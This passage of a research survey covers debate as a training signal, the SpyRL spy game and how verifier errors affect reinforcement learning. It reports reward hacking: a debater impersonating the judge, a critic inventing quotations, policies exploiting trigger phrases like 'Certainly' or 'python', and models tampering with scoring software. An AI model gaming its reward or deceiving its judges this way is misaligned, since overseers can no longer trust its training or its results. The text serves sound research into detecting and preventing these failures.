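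Experiments in language usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites three studies from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were more accurate under debate than under consultancy. Consultancy was at a disadvantage, however, because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The benefit of debate was clearest when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see.

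In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known developments in science and technology. Each person then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, with results for two model judges below.

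| Judge and procedure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| People, consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| People, debate, then a question on a related claim | 50.6 | 58.4 |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted voting | 45.8 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3 | 79.0 |

Debate clearly changed people's minds in the right direction, and consultancy didn't. But with about 100 people per experiment on average, 57.6% accuracy is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected from guessing. The test for whether the benefit carried over to related claims gives p = 1.0, which is no evidence for Carro and colleagues' conclusion that it did. A reward that is wrong two times in five would also be a poor substitute for an answer key.

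In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared debate with a fairer form of consultancy, in which the model defends its own answer. In their version of debate, a critic says whether it agrees with that answer. They tested five pairs of debater and judge on programming problems and coloured-grid puzzles, and measured how well the judge recognised both right and wrong answers. Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. The score hardly changed for the other two.

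Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairs of critic and judge are too few to establish this as a rule. Nearly all the benefit came from a single independent critique, since further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

### Training models to debate

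*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when models train to win debates, which a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of debates doesn't show. The researchers trained a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. One debater, Alice, writes a solution, the other, Bob, writes a short critique, and the judge votes eight times. Each debater's reward is their share of the votes, so if Alice gets six, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure accuracy.

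Without Bob, Alice soon learned to deceive the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions included comments impersonating the judge or Bob. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him, and stayed near its peak. Training on the answer key gave 77.3% accuracy.

The steadier accuracy matters more than the two-point gain, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training. Some of that steadiness may have come from the debate runs using a quarter of the learning rate. But in a test with a deliberately weakened judge, the judge stayed more accurate when Alice could answer Bob's critique than when she couldn't, which suggests that the arguments themselves helped.

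Bob had instructions to confirm correct solutions, but his reward rose whenever the judge rejected one, and he learned to attack nearly all of them. Against the weakened judge, he invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the problem. In early runs without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues think models trained by debate will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. They also describe work by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which the solver's accuracy improved but the critic learned to fool the judge with false objections.

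In another experiment, Bob was rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, whatever it was. He improved only slowly, although in a separate test he could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Recognizing whether a solution is right and convincing a weaker judge of it seem to be different skills. The experiments also cover only mathematics, where a final answer is right or wrong.

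### Finding the spy

Another approach is to build a game around a fact that a computer already knows. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, call this reinforcement learning with self-verifiable rewards (RLSVR). Their version, SpyRL, resembles the party game Who Is the Spy?. For summaries, it works as follows:

1. The program gives a government report to five players, all played by the same model. It secretly makes one of them the spy and hides a continuous fifth of the report from that player.
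2. Each player writes a summary.
3. The players read all five summaries and vote on which one the spy wrote.
4. The program compares each vote with its record of who the spy was.

A player earns 1 for a correct vote and 0 for a wrong one. The reward for writing depends on the votes that each summary receives. If the spy gets mₛ votes, civilian j gets mⱼ and the average civilian gets m̄, the rewards are

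spy: −β(mₛ − m̄)

civilian j: (β/4)(mₛ − m̄) − λ(mⱼ − m̄),

where β and λ are positive constants. Suppose both are 1, and the spy gets three votes, one civilian gets two and the other three get none. The spy's reward is −2.5, the suspected civilian's is −0.875, and the others get 1.125 each, so the rewards add up to zero. Training then subtracts the usual reward for each role, so that the model isn't penalized just for having been the spy. Without this correction, the trained model did worse than the original on a set of reasoning benchmarks.

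Training alternates between writing and voting. The full method raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 68.2% to 79.5%. When the researchers trained only the writing, accuracy levelled off at 72.3%. Without a spy, accuracy reached 71.6%.

### What the votes measure

Only the reward for voting can be checked exactly. The reward for writing comes from other players' opinions, and the paper's pseudocode labels it "non-verifiable". Those players are model judges, but training tests them against a known fact, which ordinary majority voting does not do.

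Players vote on who lacked the whole report, but a good summary does more than show that its writer read everything. A player can avoid suspicion by mentioning details from every part, even if a reader would want only the main finding. A sensible summary that leaves out the hidden passage might attract votes. The spy benefits from inventing a plausible version of that passage, although civilians can compare it with the full report. If all five players misunderstand the report in the same way, the mistake doesn't help identify the spy.

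Wang and colleagues offer some evidence that the votes reflect quality. In 100 games for each of two tasks, GPT-4o gave lower rankings to writing that received more votes. But these rankings included the spy's writing, and the spy had less to work with, so they don't show how well votes separate good from bad writing by civilians.

The results for creative writing are better evidence than the other comparisons in the table, which used GPT-4o as the judge. In a blind test, ten doctoral students ranked stories by different versions of Qwen3-4B.

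| SpyRL compared with | Judge | Preferred on WritingPrompts | Preferred on WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original model | Students | 80.0% | 85.0% |
| A model trained with Absolute Zero | Students | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| Training on rubrics graded by Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-4o | 59.3% | 56.2% |
| Training on rubrics graded by GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 48.9% | 48.2% |

SpyRL did about as well as training on GPT-4o's grades, where the grader alone cost roughly $900. The students' preferences make it unlikely that the model had only learned to write stories that other models rate highly. But the students judged the stories on novelty, emotion, coherence and consistency, so their preferences don't show whether SpyRL rewards true answers.

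For the congestion charge, the program could give five players a file of evidence and hide a fifth of it from one player. The votes might reward thorough use of the file, but a player who read everything but recommended a harmful policy could still look like a civilian. Designers would also have to choose the task carefully, because the benefits don't always carry over to other tasks. Models trained on summaries improved at creative writing, but after training on the mathematical version of the game, a model's stories beat the original model's only 40.9% of the time.

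## How verifier errors change what a model learns

Answer keys, unit tests, model judges and votes sometimes reward a bad answer or reject a good one. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi conclude that how often these errors occur matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger them. Errors it can't trigger are easier to analyse.

### Random errors weaken the signal

The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the probability that a verifier accepts a wrong response, and the *false-negative rate* (FNR) is the probability that it rejects a right one. Errors are *random* if the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is right or wrong.

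With a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, a right response earns 1 − FNR on average and a wrong one earns FPR. The difference is

J = 1 − FPR − FNR,

which statisticians call Youden's index. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that tosses a coin has a J of 0. J is negative if the verifier accepts wrong responses more often than right ones.

Training compares each response with its group. If a share s of the responses is right, the average reward is FPR + J·s. Subtracting this from what each kind of response earns gives the average advantages:

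right: (1 − FNR) − (FPR + J·s) = J(1 − s)

wrong: FPR − (FPR + J·s) = −J·s

Without errors, these would be 1 − s and −s, so random errors multiply both by J.

Suppose the FPR is 0.2 and the FNR is 0.1, so J is 0.7, and a quarter of the responses are right. Right responses earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones earn 0.2, so the group average is 0.375. The average advantage is +0.525 for right responses and −0.175 for wrong ones, compared with +0.75 and −0.25 with a perfect verifier. The update still favours right answers, but is only 70% as strong. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors raise from 0.43 to 0.48, so its update falls to about 63% of the strength it would have without errors.

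### Training with J above, at and below zero

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into a prediction about whole training runs. If p is the probability that the policy answers a question wrongly, then in their simplest model it changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether wrong answers become rarer or more common. As long as J is above zero, errors should slow learning without changing where it ends.

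To test the prediction, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. They ran each program's tests and reversed some of the verdicts at random. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. Each result below is an average of five runs.

| J | FPR | FNR | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
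| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The results follow the predicted order, and the model almost stopped solving problems when J was only slightly negative. But training stopped after two passes through the problems, when the runs with errors were still behind the clean one, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have caught up. Rad and colleagues also left out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Their theory predicts that, with the penalty, accuracy levels off at a value that depends on J, so random errors would lower the final accuracy too.

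False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J of 0.3. Rad and colleagues say their theory supports this, but by the long-run rates they cite, wrong answers disappear faster when there are no false negatives, which would make false negatives the more harmful error. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards explains the result better. Early in training, about 87% of answers were wrong. Accepting 70% of those makes the rewards vary much more than rejecting 70% of the few right answers, so the division weakens the signal more. By their formula, the signal at the start is more than twice as strong with false negatives alone as with false positives alone, although the difference is smaller in the groups of eight responses they used.

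### Errors a policy can learn to trigger

Real verifiers often make the same mistake whenever a response has a certain feature. For example, a string matcher always rejects 0.5 when the answer key has 1/2. Errors that depend on the question or the response are *systematic*. A systematic false positive is *exploitable* if the policy can produce the triggering feature often enough for training to reinforce it. *Reward hacking* is raising the reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure.

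Suppose a judge is always right, except that it accepts any response beginning with "Certainly". If 1% of wrong responses begin that way, the FPR is 0.01 and J is 0.99, so the judge looks almost perfect. But training rewards every response with that opening and makes it more common. Once all responses begin with "Certainly", the FPR is 1 and J is 0. Every response in a group then gets the same reward, so the rewards give GRPO no training signal.

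In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors like these to a verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because they could compute every answer, they could measure true accuracy while the policy trained on faulty rewards. The table shows the percentage of sums that two models got right on the first attempt.

| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
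|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

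Egashira and colleagues describe three outcomes. Random errors and systematic false negatives caused a *delay*, in which the policy learned more slowly but ended near the accuracy of clean training. This description understates the harm in one run, since OLMo ended 13.5 points below clean training when the verifier rejected half of its right answers. Accepting near misses or "Certainly" caused a *plateau*, in which accuracy rose and then stopped well short of the clean result, and accepting "python" caused a *collapse*.

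The two words had different effects because rewarding each one encouraged a different habit. When "Certainly" earned the reward, the models started their answers with it and then mostly did the arithmetic properly. When "python" earned the reward, they wrote Python code they could not run and then gave an arbitrary number as its result.

To measure this difference, the researchers defined a trigger's *conditional advantage*. They collected the untrained model's responses that contained the trigger and averaged the advantages those responses would have had with a correct verifier. A negative value means that responses with the trigger are worse than the model's other responses. The researchers trained about 60 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern.

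| Phrase the verifier always accepted | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

A common phrase that tended to appear in bad answers led to collapse. The model trained on "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" appeared in equally bad answers but was rarer, and the model learned to do the sums correctly before it learned to use the phrase. Phrases that tended to appear in good answers became more common as those answers did, and caused plateaus.

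The same verifier flaw can therefore ruin training for one policy without harming another. An instruction-trained Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote the trigger word "python" during training, so it learned almost as well as with a correct verifier. The trigger also had little effect on the original models when it worked only half the time.

Systematic false negatives are usually less dangerous, because the policy still has to give a right answer to get any reward. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, so its FNR was close to 1 at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by repeating words. Both models still improved at arithmetic. But if a verifier rejects every answer on some topic and the policy finds no way around this, the policy can't learn anything about that topic.

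Similar collapses happen with verifiers that nobody has deliberately broken. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to accept phrases people use to introduce an argument as answers. A policy trained against it produced just "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Policies with access to the software that scores them have sometimes learned to tamper with it.

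### "Good enough" and "destructive"

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about how much error training can tolerate. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems. Each time the model wrote a group of responses to a problem, they reversed all the test results for that group with probability p. Reversing every reward in a group turns each advantage A into −A, so the average advantage becomes

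(1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A.

This is J again, since both error rates are p.

On 90 other problems, the average score late in training was 0.890 without errors. Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered it by less than one percentage point, reversing 30% lowered it by two, and reversing 40% or more lowered it substantially. These estimates are rough, and the true loss at 20% could be almost three points.

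Reversing verdicts on individual responses did more damage than reversing them for whole groups. At an error rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864 with individual reversals and 0.891 with whole-group reversals. Individual reversals put at least one wrong verdict in 57% of groups of eight, while whole-group reversals affect 10% of groups. The comparison is based on two runs with individual reversals and six with whole-group reversals.

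Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a model that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, although the judge's rewards kept rising. An imperfect verifier was therefore good enough in their experiments when its errors were random or the judge was fairly accurate. They did not test random errors that stay the same each time a problem comes up.

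Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied errors that do stay the same. They started with mathematics problems whose answer keys were supposedly wrong answers written by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Some of these keys turned out to be right, so they removed those problems and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769. It scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than a model trained on correct keys, and no better than a model rewarded for putting any answer in a box. When only a tenth of the keys were wrong, the model scored 1.5 points lower than with correct keys.

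A wrong key causes the same grading error every time, so repeating the question doesn't average it out. For that question, the FNR is 1, so J is −FPR. The policy already tends to give the wrong answer on the key, so the false positive is easy to trigger. The average reward during training was 149% higher with the wrong keys than with correct ones. A dataset with a few wrong keys can still have an overall J close to 1, even though J is negative on those questions.

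The model trained entirely on wrong answer keys still did better on a single attempt than it had before training, perhaps because it had learned the answer format. With several attempts per problem, it scored up to 6.1 points lower than before training. In terms of the earlier dispute about what RLVR adds, training had narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

Zhu and Kang also tested mistakes made by human annotators. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when they trained on the original examples instead of the corrected ones. Wrong answer keys can therefore do harm even when the errors don't come from the model being trained.

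Unit tests with gaps had a milder effect. Gupta and Joshi describe *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a *preregistered* study, meaning that its author fixed the plan before running the experiment. It used basic Python problems whose original tests let some wrong programs through. These tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on held-out problems differed by only 0.20. The higher reward was therefore a measurement error, and by itself it would have made the policy look better than it was. Reward from false positives didn't grow over 800 training steps. This may be because different wrong programs passed on each problem, so the policy couldn't learn a single habit that exploited all the gaps.

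### Why more attempts don't rescue a weak verifier

People often use a verifier to choose among a model's many attempts, without training the model. Suppose the verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. The table shows what happens to 100,000 attempts, depending on how often the model is right.

| Attempts that are right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
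|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 900 | 92% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 990 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 999 | 9% |

The same verifier that is useful on an easy problem is nearly useless on a hard one, where people need it most. Increasing the number of attempts tenfold, to a million, would produce ten times as many accepted answers, but the same share would be wrong. If only 1% of attempts are right, the verifier would have to be about 9,800 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one for 99% of accepted answers to be right.

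False negatives matter much less here. If a verifier never accepts a wrong answer but rejects 90% of right ones, people need ten times as many attempts on average, but they can trust whatever passes. This is why repeated attempts work so well with Lean, as long as the formal statement is the intended one.

Many verifiers score answers, and people can choose the threshold score for accepting one. A *ROC curve* plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted at every threshold. Taking the highest-scoring of many attempts is like setting a very strict threshold, so the result depends on the end of the curve where almost no wrong answers are accepted. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the theory in *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner and colleagues, 2025), which studies this case, that end of the curve limits the accuracy anyone can reach, and people can't predict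 the limit from measurements made with little computing.

A small test reveals little about very rare errors. A verifier that accepts 1% of wrong answers has a 37% chance of accepting none in a test of 100 wrong answers. One that accepts 0.01% has a 99% chance. Both could get a perfect score, but the first would let through 100 times as many wrong answers in a long search.

The verifier in the table has a J of 0.99, so it could still be excellent for training if its errors were random. A right answer would always earn the reward and any given wrong answer would earn it 1% of the time, so the policy would gradually shift towards the right answer. But this would not happen if the errors were systematic and the wrong answers that passed all contained the same mistake. With 1% of attempts right, that mistake would be about as common as the right answer and would earn the same reward every time,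 so training would not reinforce the right answer more than the mistake.

### Why early measurements mislead

Developers usually measure a verifier's error rates on a fixed set of answers, but training changes the answers the verifier has to judge. The "Certainly" example shows how far the false positive rate can rise once a policy learns to exploit a flaw in the verifier.

A verifier with a lower error rate can led to worse training results. Egashira and colleagues tested one verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer and another that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided verifier made fewer errors at the start, because it accepted only some of the wrong answers that the other accepted. Yet models trained with it did worse, especially OLMo, apparently because they learned to answer consistently too high or too low.

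Error rates can also change without reward hacking, because better models make mistakes that are harder to notice. Gupta and Joshi cite tests of a judge that had no answer key. It rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones, so its FPR rose from 0.32 to 0.83. If its FNR had stayed at 0.1, J would have fallen from 0.58 to 0.07. The judge also rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter, so a policy trained on its verdicts would be credited least often for right answers to the problems where it had the most to learn. These tests involved no reinforcement learning, and there is little direct evidence about how the errors of judges with an answer key change during training.

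Measuring accuracy in advance is still somewhat useful. In another study from the survey, judges that were at least 92% accurate improved a policy, while those that were at most 81% accurate made it worse than it was before training. But a more accurate checker may hardly improve the policy, as happened with xVerify.

### Remedies and the errors they address

If errors are random and their rates are known, a simple calculation removes their average effect. It replaces each reward r with

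(r − FPR) / J.

Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of wrong responses and rejects 10% of right ones, so J = 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7. The corrected reward is 0.8/0.7 ≈ 1.14 for an accepted response and −0.2/0.7 ≈ −0.29 for a rejected one. A right response then earns 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 ≈ 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 ≈ 0. The corrected rewards vary more from one response to the next, and this variation becomes very large as J approaches zero. GRPO's own subtraction and division would cancel the correction if it were applied first, so it has to be applied after that step.

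Cai and colleagues tested a correction of this type and another that needs only the FNR. To estimate the FNR during training, they had a small model recheck about 10% of the answers that the rules rejected. When the verifier wrongly rejected certain answer formats, the second correction raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gains over a rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

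When half the answer keys were wrong, the correction did no better overall than ordinary GRPO, even though Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rate. An average error rate doesn't show which questions have wrong keys, so the correction treats questions with right and wrong keys the same way.

The table compares the main remedies. The results come from Gupta and Joshi's survey, except those for Cai and colleagues' correction and for occasionally using a correct verifier.

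| Remedy | Errors it was tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting rewards for known error rates | Random errors, rejected formats | Helps, but fails on wrong answer keys |
| Having a small model recheck rejected answers | False negatives from rule-based checkers | Modest gains |
| Correcting the keys or tests | Wrong keys, tests with gaps | The only remedy that worked for wrong keys; repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false positives |
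| Retraining a judge on text that had fooled it | Exploitable false positives | Prevented all eight collapses, but newly found text still fooled it 9% to 31% of the time |
| Renaming the objects in logic tasks | Listing labels instead of finding a rule | Closed that loophole only |
| Using a correct verifier for some training steps | Exploitable false positives | Cured plateaus easily and collapses with difficulty |

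Egashira and colleagues tested the last remedy on their arithmetic task. With a correct verifier on one step in ten, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required a correct verifier on every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept using the trigger. Because the faulty verifier accepted all its responses, the policy learned only from the steps with the correct verifier.

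Gupta and Joshi report that no remedy has been shown to work against all three kinds of error (random, systematic and exploitable). Only seven studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's error rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted score that is not used in the reward. A computer can supply that score for arithmetic, but developers would need people to judge a sample of the answers when the task is advice on a congestion charge, and those people could miss the same faults as the verifier.
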